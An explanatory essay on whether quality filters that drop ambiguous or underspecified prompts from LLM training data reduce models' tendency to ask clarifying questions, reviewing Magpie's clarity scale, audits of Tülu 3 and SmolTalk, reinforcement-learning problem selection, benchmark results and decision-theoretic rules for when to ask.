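# Does removing ambiguous prompts from training data stop language models from asking clarifying questions?

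## Ambiguous prompts and the four claims inside the question

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn first from huge collections of text and later from much smaller collections of prompts, which are requests like those a user might type. Developers choose these prompts and often discard ones that look unclear or incomplete. Some use filters that score clarity directly. But users still send unclear requests. The worry is that a model whose training prompts are all clear never learns to ask what a user meant, and guesses instead.

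Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a test of whether models hold back when they cannot know the answer, give a short example from a dog owner: "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, and the owner has left it out. A model can respond in four ways:

- It can make a silent guess. It picks a plausible weight, say 10 kg, and tells the owner to give 50 mg. Nothing in the reply shows that a weight went into it, so the owner of a 30 kg dog will give a third of the right dose without noticing.
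- It can state an assumption and proceed: 50 mg if the dog weighs 10 kg, and 5 mg more for each further kilogram. The owner can now correct the weight.
- It can ask a clarifying question, which is a question to the user whose answer would change what the model does. Asking for the dog's weight counts. Asking for her name does not.
- It can abstain, declining to name a dose because the weight is missing. An abstention need not include a question.

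Real replies mix these behaviors, and researchers count the mixtures differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that doesn't directly answer as an abstention, including one that asks for the weight, so you can't tell from a model's score on their test how many questions it asked. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) adds a behavior similar to stating an assumption, in which the model lists up to five readings of a request and answers each.

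None of the four is right in every case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, has an example for most of them. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume the user means the city in New York and say so; replying only with a question about which Rochester is a violation. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the assistant should find out which team, unless it already has a clue, such as a record that the user follows the San Francisco team. If a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the assistant should ask for the name of the medication; refusing outright and guessing ibuprofen are both violations. These verdicts come from weighing the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question.

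### Ambiguous, underspecified and unanswerable

An ambiguous prompt is a request that someone can reasonably read in two or more ways that call for different responses. The Giants question is ambiguous because each team's roster would be a complete answer. An underspecified prompt leaves out information the model needs to choose the right response. The dog owner's question has only one sensible reading, but it is missing a number. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from AI agents' tasks, makes the same distinction. Its examples of underspecified tasks include booking a "reasonable" flight with no budget and sending a report to "the team" in a company that has several.

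An unanswerable problem has no determinable answer as stated. Researchers often make one by deleting a premise. Kirichenko and colleagues took math word problems and cut everything before the final question, leaving something like "How many apples does she have left?" without the numbers needed to answer it. Read literally, the dose question is unanswerable too, but the dog's owner can weigh her. Usually nobody can supply the numbers missing from the apple problem, so a model can at most point out that they are missing. Some questions stay unanswerable whatever the user adds, because nobody knows the answer, so a clarifying question is useless.

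These categories overlap, and other authors divide them differently. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training coding models to ask questions, gives formal definitions. Let R be the stated requirements, H the set of all programs that satisfy R, and H* the set of programs the user would accept.

- A problem is ambiguous if H* is strictly smaller than H, so that some program meets every stated requirement and is still wrong.
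- It is incomplete if adding a missing requirement to R would shrink H to exactly H*. Every incomplete problem is therefore also ambiguous.
- It is inconsistent if H is empty, because no program can satisfy all the requirements at once.

Their example is a function that should return a list "with elements incremented by a number", which is ambiguous because any number fits the description. If the description instead specified an increment of 1 while the worked example turned [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5], the problem would be inconsistent. Taken literally, the formal definition of ambiguity is very broad, since some program nearly always satisfies the wording of a request without doing what the person wanted. The word "reasonably" in the everyday definition is meant to exclude such readings.

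*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) treats ambiguity as one type of underspecification, rather than the reverse. It groups unclear references ("the Giants") with missing components ("what's the capital?"), unsettled perspective (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily) and unstated standards (the "best" smartwatches). A paper about "ambiguity" and a paper about "underspecification" may therefore be testing the same thing or different things, and readers can tell only by comparing the example prompts.

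Unclear requests are also common in everyday speech. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, gives the example "When did we become a unified country?", which is clear to a compatriot but not to a listener who cannot tell where the speaker comes from. People leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, and a task can be ill-posed even when the assistant could carry out every interpretation of it. People also leave out what they cannot yet express. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, compared researchers' first queries to AI research tools with their later reformulations and sorted the omissions into scope (a period, a place, a population), precise technical terms, and preferences about the answer.

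Sometimes people haven't settled on what they want, so a clarifying question can't uncover it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a manager who asks a colleague to look into "the Henderson account", rejects the resulting risk analysis, and cannot explain what they wanted instead. Asking "what did you mean?" at the start would not have helped much, but offering a draft or a choice between two concrete options might have.

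### Where prompts enter training

A quality filter is a rule or model that scores training examples and discards those below a threshold. Developers can apply one at any of four stages, and the consequences differ by stage.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This text has no prompts in the strict sense, so a filter drops whole documents. The remaining documents presumably contain plenty of people asking each other what they mean, in forum threads for instance, so the model has probably seen some clarifying questions by the end of this stage.

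Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the training data as curated pairs of instructions and responses, and the objective as making each response more probable given its instruction. A filter that removes a prompt also removes its response, so if that response was a good clarifying question, the model has one fewer example to imitate.

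Preference training makes a language model more likely to give responses that people rank highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then optimise the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. People should rank an answer above a clarifying question when the prompt is perfectly clear, so if all the prompts are clear, clarifying questions have little chance of ranking higher.

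In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, and an automatic check compares its final answer with a reference answer to decide the reward. Problems with two defensible answers, or with none, are hard to check this way, and a simple check will mark a sensible clarifying question as a failure. Developers thus have a reason to drop such problems even if they have no view about clarity. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that reinforcement learning reshapes what a model already does and "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". A reward for asking clarifying questions therefore has no effect until the model asks them at least occasionally.

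Not every developer uses all four stages. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training when they build reasoning models and agents. Most developers also release only the finished model, so outsiders can't easily tell what each stage changed. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model whose developers published the weights from every major stage, so anyone can give the same unclear request to successive versions.

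### Ability and disposition

A model that never asks clarifying questions may be unable to detect that information is missing, or it may detect the gap and answer anyway. The first possibility concerns the model's ability (what it can do when prompted), and the second concerns its disposition (what it does by default).

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction mathematically, using the terms capability and propensity. In its model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. If θ is the strength of the propensity, and a task tolerates values between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, the chance of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply it rises. The product is high between the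 limits and falls on both sides. Asking questions fits this pattern, since a model that asks too little does badly on the dog owner's request and one that asks too much does badly on the Rochester request. A higher rate of questions is therefore not automatically an improvement.

It is easier to observe what a model tends to do than to show that it lacks an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A single failure does not show that the capability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a comparison with a child who fails a psychological test because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Likewise, a model that replies "50 mg" to the dog owner may name the dog's weight when asked what else it needs to know. If it still fails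 across many wordings and requests, a missing ability becomes the better explanation.

A model may also fail to ask a clarifying question because it lacks the knowledge to see that the prompt is ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films can't offer a second reading, even though the question is still ambiguous. Learning about the other film would help it do so, while more practice with unclear prompts might not.

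### The four claims

The question of whether filtering stops models from asking bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Filters remove ambiguous prompts. An audit can test this. Researchers can read a filter's rules, or run it over prompts that people have labelled clear or unclear, and count what it drops. The result is not a foregone conclusion: a filter built to catch garbled or truncated text may well pass the Giants question, which is short, grammatical and ambiguous. An audit cannot show what happens to a model afterwards.

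2. Their removal takes away examples or rewards that would have taught asking. Here the evidence lies in the responses that went with the discarded prompts, and in how raters, reward models and automatic checks score a clarifying question. If most of the discarded responses were silent guesses, the filter removed lessons in guessing, and the model may be better off without them. Theory helps with working out what should follow in each case, but it cannot supply the contents of the discarded data.

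3. Models trained this way ask less than they otherwise would. The word "otherwise" calls for a comparison. The cleanest would train two copies of one model, by the same method and on the same amount of data, with the filter on for one and off for the other, and then count questions on clear as well as unclear requests. Comparing a model before and after a whole training stage is weaker evidence, because a stage changes many things at once. Experiments that add examples of good questions show that data can teach asking. They leave open whether any filter had taken such examples away.

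4. What is lost is ability and not only disposition. Tests of recognition bear on this: ask the model outright whether a request is unclear, or tell it to ask whenever it needs to, and see whether the behaviour appears. If one line of instruction restores it, training changed a default, which is cheap to change back. If it takes extensive retraining, something deeper is probably missing.

Wu and colleagues come close to asserting the middle of this chain. They argue that a coding model trained only on complete, unambiguous examples is at a systematic disadvantage in recognising gaps, and they suspect the problem comes from a common assumption in training data that instructions are always precise. This is a hypothesis about what the data contain, and they do not document a filter that removed ambiguous prompts.

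### Why a low rate of questions is weak evidence

Suppose an assistant almost never asks. Filtering would explain that, but so would several other things, starting with a deliberate choice by the developer. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, an assistant should typically attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would cost too much or the task is too unclear to attempt. OpenAI even lists a case where asking is the error: a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript, with nothing but code in the output, and the assistant asks where the code will run. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar expectation for agents, which should fill in details on their own while taking care over side effects in the real world. (The company revised the *Model Spec* again in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release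 Notes* (2026).)

Training can also stop a model from asking clarifying questions without anyone intending it. OpenAI acknowledges that training sometimes teaches behaviour at odds with its own specification, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Raters might prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question. Ambiguous prompts might have stayed in the data, paired with responses that guess what the user meant. Or the test may be at fault, if it gives the model a single prompt and no one to answer its questions.

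The opposite inference also fails. A developer could filter out every unclear prompt and then add a few thousand hand-written examples of good clarifying questions. The resulting model might ask often, but no one could tell from its rate of questions what effect the filter had.

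## What quality filters remove and what their developers measured

Whether filters remove ambiguous prompts depends on what they score. For open datasets, much of the evidence comes from a single rating scale. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the scale along with a method for producing training data. Other researchers have since used the scale to audit datasets they did not make.

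Chat models receive each user message between fixed markers. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's chat model, only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it. The likeliest continuation was a user prompt, so the model wrote a plausible one. The researchers then gave it that prompt to answer. Repeating this produced 4 million pairs of prompts and responses, 3 million (Magpie-Air) from the version with 8 billion parameters and 1 million (Magpie-Pro) from the version with 70 billion.

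### The Magpie scale

To sort this material, the researchers had the smaller Llama model grade each prompt for clarity, specificity and coherence. Their instructions define five grades:

- Very poor: the prompt is unclear, vague or incoherent, and it lacks essential information.
- Poor: the prompt is somewhat unclear or lacks important details. "It requires significant clarification."
- Average: the prompt is moderately clear, but a full understanding may take some more information.
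- Good: the prompt is clear and specific, with enough context to understand what the user intends.
- Excellent: the prompt is very clear and contains everything needed for a comprehensive response.

By these definitions, a prompt that calls for a clarifying question is usually a poor prompt.

One of Magpie's published prompts asks for a Python program that works out what a customer owes. It lists the inputs (a name, a quantity and a unit price), the calculation, including 8% sales tax, and everything the program should display. Nothing important is missing, so it should get "excellent". A shorter version, "Write a program for my orders", would leave out the programming language and what the program should do with an order. It would need more than the "some additional information" that the "average" grade allows for, so it fits "poor", and a strict grader could call it "very poor".

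The dog owner's question about prednisone is harder to rate. Her request is clear, which is roughly what "good" requires, but nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight, which points to "poor". The scale uses a single rating for whether a request is understandable and whether it contains enough information to fulfil, and underspecified prompts are often understandable but incomplete.

A grader model that interprets "the giants" only as the San Francisco baseball team will rate the request for the roster as clear. A model can only mark down ambiguity it detects, so a filter built on this scale probably removes conspicuously vague prompts and keeps subtly ambiguous ones. In Magpie's case, a model from the same family also wrote the responses, so the remaining ambiguous prompts are probably paired with responses that guess the meaning without saying so. If so, the filter reduces the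 number of unclear prompts but keeps the ones most likely to teach guessing. The paper doesn't test this.

The grades also depend on which model assigns them. When Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model grade Magpie-Air, it gave higher marks than Llama had. They took this as a sign that the data were good regardless of the grader. It also means that a rule such as "keep good or better" removes different amounts of data depending on the grader.

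Xu and colleagues offer seven ready-made filters, one for Magpie-Air and six for Magpie-Pro. At least four keep only prompts graded "good" or "excellent". Another also keeps "average" prompts, and its published scores match those of the main filtered dataset, Magpie-Pro-300K-Filtered. So the best-known result from this work probably comes from a filter that removed the two lowest grades but kept "average" prompts.

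Besides checking the prompt's grade, the filters remove near-duplicates, and most require a minimum score from a reward model. Six of the seven then keep only the longest remaining responses. This last condition could affect clarifying questions more than the prompt's grade does. "Which Giants do you mean?" is five words long, so almost any attempt at an answer would be kept ahead of it, even if the prompt were graded excellent.

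### What the scale finds in two open datasets

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applied the scale to two of the largest open collections for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning mixture for Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 940,000 examples. SmolTalk, which Hugging Face assembled for its small SmolLM2 models, has just over a million. The researchers graded the prompts with a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, after finding that a Qwen model of similar size rated far more of them excellent.

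| Share of prompts (%) | Excellent | Good | Average | Poor | Very poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, all | 62.8 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tülu 3, single-turn | 64.7 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Tülu 3, multi-turn | 22.1 | 34.3 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 11.4 |
| SmolTalk, all | 61.2 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| SmolTalk, single-turn | 79.4 | 15.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| SmolTalk, multi-turn | 53.5 | 27.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 6.4 |

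(The counts behind the SmolTalk rows add up to about 307,000, not the million or so in the dataset, so those shares may come from a sample.)

More than 80% of the prompts in each dataset are rated good or excellent, and roughly 10% are rated poor or very poor. In Tülu 3, that 10% is about 101,000 prompts, so its developers did not remove every unclear prompt. However, the audit covers only the prompts they kept, not the rest of the 23.3 million candidates they had collected.

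The true number of ambiguous prompts could be higher or lower than 101,000. Djuhera and colleagues describe two conversations whose opening prompts were graded "poor". In one, the assistant speaks first and the prompt misspells the name of the cartoon character Johnny Bravo. The grader penalised both features, though neither makes the request unclear. But some prompts with higher grades must be ambiguous in ways the grader missed.

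In Tülu 3, fewer than 1% of mathematics prompts are graded poor or very poor, compared with 19% of requests for information, 28% of requests for advice and 39% of brainstorming requests. Good advice often depends on circumstances that the user hasn't mentioned. A filter that drops low-graded prompts will therefore remove the largest shares of the kinds of request where a clarifying question is most likely to help.

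Tülu 3 also consists mostly of single-turn examples (95%), which have one prompt and one response. Such an example can teach a model to ask a clarifying question, but not what to do with the user's reply. SmolTalk is 70% multi-turn, so a much larger share of its examples could show this.

In both datasets, low grades are more common for prompts that open multi-turn conversations than for single-turn prompts. In Tülu 3, 26.5% of multi-turn conversations open with a poor or very poor prompt, compared with 10.4% of single-turn examples. One explanation is that people keep talking when their first message hasn't got them what they wanted. This fits the second of the two "poor" examples, in which the user begins with a vague, ungrammatical message and adds detail in later turns, and the assistant eventually gives a full and relevant answer. A model that judged the whole conversation gave it 5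 out of 5, the same score it gave nearly 90% of the multi-turn conversations in each dataset.

Djuhera and colleagues see this as evidence that conversations can recover from a poor start. But in their account the user supplies the missing detail, and they don't mention the assistant asking for it. They also don't count how many conversations contain a clarifying question from the assistant, and you would need that count to say what a filter removes.

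### What the TuluTalk rule drops

After the audit, Djuhera and colleagues built a smaller dataset, TuluTalk, from the best of the two collections. Their first recipe was strict:

- A multi-turn conversation needed an "excellent" prompt and a score of 5.
- A single-turn example needed an "excellent" prompt and a response that scored above the median for such prompts, according to a reward model.

This recipe removed every prompt graded "good" or lower. It also changed the mix of tasks. In a trial on about a tenth of the data, requests for information fell to 12% of the examples, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk.

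The final recipe starts with the same selection, then restores some examples in task categories that shrank too much. For those categories, it accepts "excellent" prompts with somewhat lower response scores. It also accepts prompts rated "good", the lowest rating allowed, if the conversation scored 5 or the single response scored in the top quarter for "good" prompts.

The final recipe is looser than the first, but not for the prompts that matter most here. It excludes everything in Tülu 3 graded "average" or below, about 154,000 prompts, which removes 16% of the single-turn examples and 44% of the multi-turn conversations. Both recipes exclude conversations that began vaguely and ended well, because a perfect score for the conversation can't make up for a "poor" opening.

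Requiring a high response score may also remove clarifying questions. Djuhera and colleagues found that responses to excellent single-turn prompts mostly scored between +1 and +5, while responses to very poor ones mostly scored between −11 and −7. They conclude that models answer badly written prompts badly. This is plausible, but the reward model might also give low scores to sensible replies to vague prompts, including replies that ask what the user meant. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

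Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in a later audit titled *When Data Is the Algorithm*, took the rare step of examining the responses themselves. They graded five open datasets for preference training, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. In the code-only dataset, the preferred responses to "very poor" prompts had surprisingly high reward scores. The researchers found that many of these prompts had contradictory requirements or missing information, but the preferred responses still produced working code by making reasonable assumptions or inventing a simple example to work on.

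A filter that removed these responses would not remove clarifying questions, whether the responses were silent guesses or stated their assumptions. This is one grade in one dataset of code, so it is weak evidence about requests for advice. Still, it goes against the assumption that discarding a vague prompt usually also discards a good clarifying question.

### Filters that look at something else

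Many quality filters don't score clarity. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Most look for unreliable labels, for instance by dropping pairs where several reward models disagree with the human choice, but a few evaluate the prompt or how well it predicts the response.

One of these filters counts the topics and tasks in each prompt. A model attaches descriptive tags, and the filter keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most. The full request for an order program would presumably get several tags, perhaps for coding, arithmetic and input handling, while "Write a program for my orders" might get one. Such a filter probably removes short, vague prompts as a side effect, but it would also remove short, clear ones, such as a request for the capital of France. A long, ambiguous request could still pass easily.

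Another measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. It uses perplexity, a number that is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For a prompt x and a response y, the score for "instruction-following difficulty" is

IFD(x, y) = perplexity of y given x ÷ perplexity of y alone.

Yeh and Li first remove examples that score above 1, because the prompt makes the response harder to predict in these examples, which suggests that the two don't match. They then remove the lowest-scoring 10% to 40%, on the theory that the model has little to learn from them.

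As an invented example, suppose the code for an order program has a perplexity of 20 on its own. After the detailed prompt, which names the inputs and the tax rate, its perplexity might fall to 8, for a score of 0.4. After the vague prompt, which leaves much more open, it might fall only to 16, for a score of 0.8. The filter would then drop the clear prompt before the vague one. If real data behave like this, the filter would increase the share of vague prompts, each paired with a response based on one version of the task.

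*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute, reports even broader criteria. Its developers scored fine-tuning examples for educational value, logical soundness, coherent reasoning, factual consistency and safety, and discarded about half of them. They didn't list clarity of the request as a criterion, although they also discarded material they considered noisy or uninformative. They filtered refusals separately to remove excessive ones. If a response declines to name a dose because the dog's weight is missing, an automatic filter could classify it as an excessive refusal, and the report doesn't say how such a response would be classified.

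### Problems with checkable answers

*ZGCM-1* also shows how developers select problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in one recent pipeline. The selection starts before reinforcement learning does.

While preparing reasoning data for a late phase of pretraining, the developers sorted examples partly by "self-containment", or whether a problem includes everything needed to solve it. This comes close to a direct test for underspecification. They put some of the examples that failed into a group for rewriting instead of deleting them. When a question seemed valuable but its worked solution was unsuitable, stronger models reconstructed or improved the question as a standalone problem. An audit that counts only deleted examples would miss these rewrites, which may have filled in missing details.

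For reinforcement learning itself, the developers filtered problems by difficulty. They had the model attempt each problem several times and removed those it already solved often. During training, the method compares attempts at the same problem and favours those with above-average rewards. If every attempt gets the same reward, none is above average, so the system replaces the problem with another.

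These rules treat unanswerable problems differently from ambiguous ones. Suppose the question "How many apples does she have left?" has lost its numbers, but the checker still expects the original answer, 7. If none of the model's 16 attempts gives 7, all of them get zero, so the problem drops out and the model learns nothing from it. If one attempt happens to give 7, training rewards that lucky guess and makes the other 15 attempts less likely, including any that pointed out the missing numbers.

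The question "What is half of six plus two?" has two possible answers, 4 and 5. If the checker expects 5 and the model gives each answer half the time, half of the attempts earn a reward. The problem therefore counts as medium difficulty, which is the kind the selection rule is meant to keep. Training will then push the model towards 5 without rewarding it for mentioning the other reading. A pipeline that selects by difficulty can therefore remove impossible problems but keep ambiguous ones. To remove both, developers would need an explicit check for clarity or for a unique answer.

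Filtering for success can also remove clarifying questions from the records of AI agents at work. In a side experiment, the *ZGCM-1* developers collected 22,309 runs in which an agent worked at a computer terminal, and made a subset of the 15,748 that passed an automatic test of the result. A run that stopped to ask the user for a missing requirement would normally fail such a test, because the work would be unfinished. The developers did not use this subset in the main training run.

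### What happened to the scores

Developers filter training data because they expect better models, and several have published comparisons of models trained with more and less filtering. In the table below, "before" refers to the raw or less filtered data and "after" to the more filtered data. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Source | Data, before and after | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
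| Xu and colleagues | Magpie-Pro, 300,000 raw / 300,000 filtered | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 21.65 | 25.08 |
| | | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| | Magpie-Air, 300,000 raw / 300,000 filtered | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 21.99 | 22.66 |
| | | Arena-Hard | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Tülu 3 sample of 100,000 / TuluTalk-80k | Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.03 | 64.38 |
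| | | Code (HumanEval) | 50.61 | 48.76 |
| | | Mean of 14 benchmarks | 48.07 | 48.33 |
| | Tülu 3 and SmolTalk combined / final TuluTalk | Mean of 14 benchmarks | 50.74 | 51.62 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Tülu 3 preference data / UltraMix-170k | Instruction following (IFEval) | 80.35 | 79.38 |
| | | Mean of 14 benchmarks | 53.96 | 54.16 |
| *ZGCM-1* | Full fine-tuning pool / about half of it | Mean of 6 benchmarks | 67.78 | 68.83 |

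Most of the averages rose, though usually by about a point or less. The clearest success was with Magpie-Pro, where the model trained on filtered data scored higher on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. It even outscored a model trained on the full million raw examples. In both benchmarks, a GPT model compares the trained model's responses to user requests with those of a fixed rival. Part of the gain could come from the GPT judge's preference for long responses, since the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 7.3 points without a correction for length and by only 3.4 with it. Length doesn't explain all of the gain, though, because a model trained on data chosen by a filter that ignored response length still scored 24.85 on the corrected measure and 18.4 on Arena-Hard.

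Raising the threshold from "average" to "good" helped Magpie-Pro much less. The corrected win rate was nearly the same (25.08 and 25.15), the uncorrected rate fell from 29.47 to 26.50, and Arena-Hard stayed at 18.9. The stricter filter also excluded very easy prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing moderately clear ones. Still, these results don't suggest that removing them helped much.

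TuluTalk's first recipe, which produced TuluTalk-80k, lowered scores more clearly. In the table, which gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the model trained on it scored 1.65 points lower than with the Tülu 3 sample on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, and 1.85 points lower on HumanEval, which tests short programs. Djuhera and colleagues attributed the drops to the loss of task variety and put about 3,000 examples back. That raised the HumanEval score to 51.22, but IFEval fell further, to 63.94. On a smaller model, the same change raised IFEval by more than 3 points. In the full-sized version, the Llama model trained on TuluTalk scored 74.84 on IFEval, almost the same as with the two source datasets simply combined (74.94). The main benefit of filtering there was matching the results of a dataset more than twice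 as large.

In the preference data experiments, scores rose when the researchers added some prompts rated only "average". UltraMix-170k took only "good" and "excellent" prompts from the five datasets, and instruction following and code again suffered. The researchers first added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 requests for information and reasoning whose prompts were rated "average" but whose preferred responses scored highly. With the last addition, the Llama model's IFEval score rose from 80.19 to 81.13 and its overall mean from 55.36 to 56.04. A Qwen model also improved.

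The 3,000 prompts were deliberately chosen from categories that had run short, and they were not compared with 3,000 "good" prompts from the same categories. The gain might therefore come from the tasks or the strong responses rather than the prompts' vagueness. The result does show that a strict clarity threshold can remove examples that help even on ordinary benchmarks.

For *ZGCM-1*, pruning raised the mean of the six benchmarks by 1.05 points, or 6.3 points in total. BBH, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10.1 points. If BBH is one of the six, as the report's wording implies, the other five fell by a combined 3.8 points. The developers acknowledge losses on some tasks, but their summary, that quality matters more than volume, oversimplifies these mixed results.

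Yeh and Li's results are mixed too. Keeping the prompts with the most tags raised the average reward on two of their four datasets, left it about the same on one and lowered it on the other. Filtering by instruction-following difficulty lowered it on all four, in one case from 6.00 to 3.97. Both methods also shrank the datasets, so it is hard to separate the effect of which prompts were removed from the effect of having less data.

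### Did anyone measure clarification?

None of these comparisons reports how often a model asked a clarifying question, or whether it noticed that a request was unclear. The benchmarks test other things:

- Xu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for their comparisons of raw and filtered data. They tested the filtered models further on WildBench, which uses real user requests, on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and on TrustLLM, which covers safety, fairness and privacy.
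- Both papers by Djuhera and colleagues used the same 14 benchmarks. They cover knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA, GPQA), reasoning (ARC-C, BBH, MuSR), common sense (HellaSwag, WinoGrande), instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) and code (HumanEval, HumanEval+).
- Yeh and Li used a reward model's scores and the rate at which a model trained on cleaned data beat or tied with one trained on the original data.
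- The *ZGCM-1* developers tested their finished model mainly on mathematics, code, knowledge, instruction following and web search.

Some of these benchmarks measure related behavior. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and TrustLLM counts refusals of harmful requests. But a model can do well on both and still make up a detail the user left out, such as a dog's weight, instead of asking for it.

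These tests would also hide a loss of clarifying questions. Most score a single response to a single request, so on GSM8K a clarifying question counts as a wrong answer. On Arena-Hard it is compared with a full attempt at the task and will probably lose. A model that stopped asking questions would seldom score worse on such tests and might score better. Some of the gains from filtering may have come from this, but the published scores don't show whether they did.

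The missing experiment is feasible because Djuhera and colleagues have released Tülu 3 and SmolTalk with a grade attached to nearly every prompt. Someone could train one model on Tülu 3 without its 101,000 poor and very poor prompts, train another without an equal number of better-graded prompts from the same task categories, and then test both on clear and unclear requests. Before training, they could read a few hundred of the low-graded examples and count how many responses ask a question. This would take little work and would show whether the filter had any examples of clarifying questions to remove.

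### What is unknown about closed laboratories

This evidence comes from open datasets, and the models in the filtering comparisons have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the scale of leading assistants. The companies behind those assistants publish much less about their data. Djuhera and colleagues note that most leading models are released without their preference data, and the same is largely true of fine-tuning data. Companies that release a model's weights may still withhold its training data. Anyone can download Llama-3-Instruct, for example, but Meta has kept private the more than 10 million examples used in its later training.

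Magpie provides weak evidence about that private data. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model draws on its memory of training prompts when it writes user prompts from nothing but an opening marker. If they are right, Magpie's prompts should loosely resemble Meta's. Most of Magpie's prompts got a grade of "average" or better, but the grader was another Llama model. Models also tend to produce typical text, so rare and messy prompts could be missing from Magpie even if Meta's data had many of them.

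Closed laboratories generally don't disclose whether they score prompts for clarity, what threshold they use, or whether they rewrite unclear prompts instead of dropping them. They also don't disclose whether they add examples of good clarifying questions afterwards.

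## What training theory predicts when ambiguous prompts are removed

Removing an ambiguous prompt costs a model a lesson in asking only if a question would have been a good response to it. Often it wouldn't have been. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a simple test. An assistant should ask when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question.

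Suppose a user asks for a chart of last quarter's sales. Of the people who send this request, 70% mean the calendar quarter and 30% mean their company's financial quarter. Redoing the chart would take the user ten minutes, while answering a question would take one. If the assistant guesses the calendar quarter, the user loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the split is 95 to 5, the user loses only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes on average, so the assistant should guess. With these times, the break-even point is a 10% chance of being wrong.

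The request has a second reasonable reading in both cases, so labeling requests "ambiguous" or "clear" doesn't distinguish them. Whether to ask depends on how likely the leading reading is. This probably also explains why OpenAI wants its assistant to ask which Giants a user means but not which Rochester. Both names have several readings, but only Rochester has one that is much more likely than the rest.

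### Refinements to the rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the rule to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, opened the calendar above the upper one and asked in between. The thresholds depended on how bad each mistake would be. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone focused on other work, so the upper threshold was higher in that case.

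More recent work uses the same comparison. *CATWAY* (2026), which concerns instructions to robots, requires the answer to reduce the cost of the robot's decision by more than the question costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general formula:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now.

The assistant asks a clarifying question if this exceeds the loss from asking. The formula reduces to the simple rule if the user's answer always reveals the right reading of the prompt and the assistant then does the task correctly.

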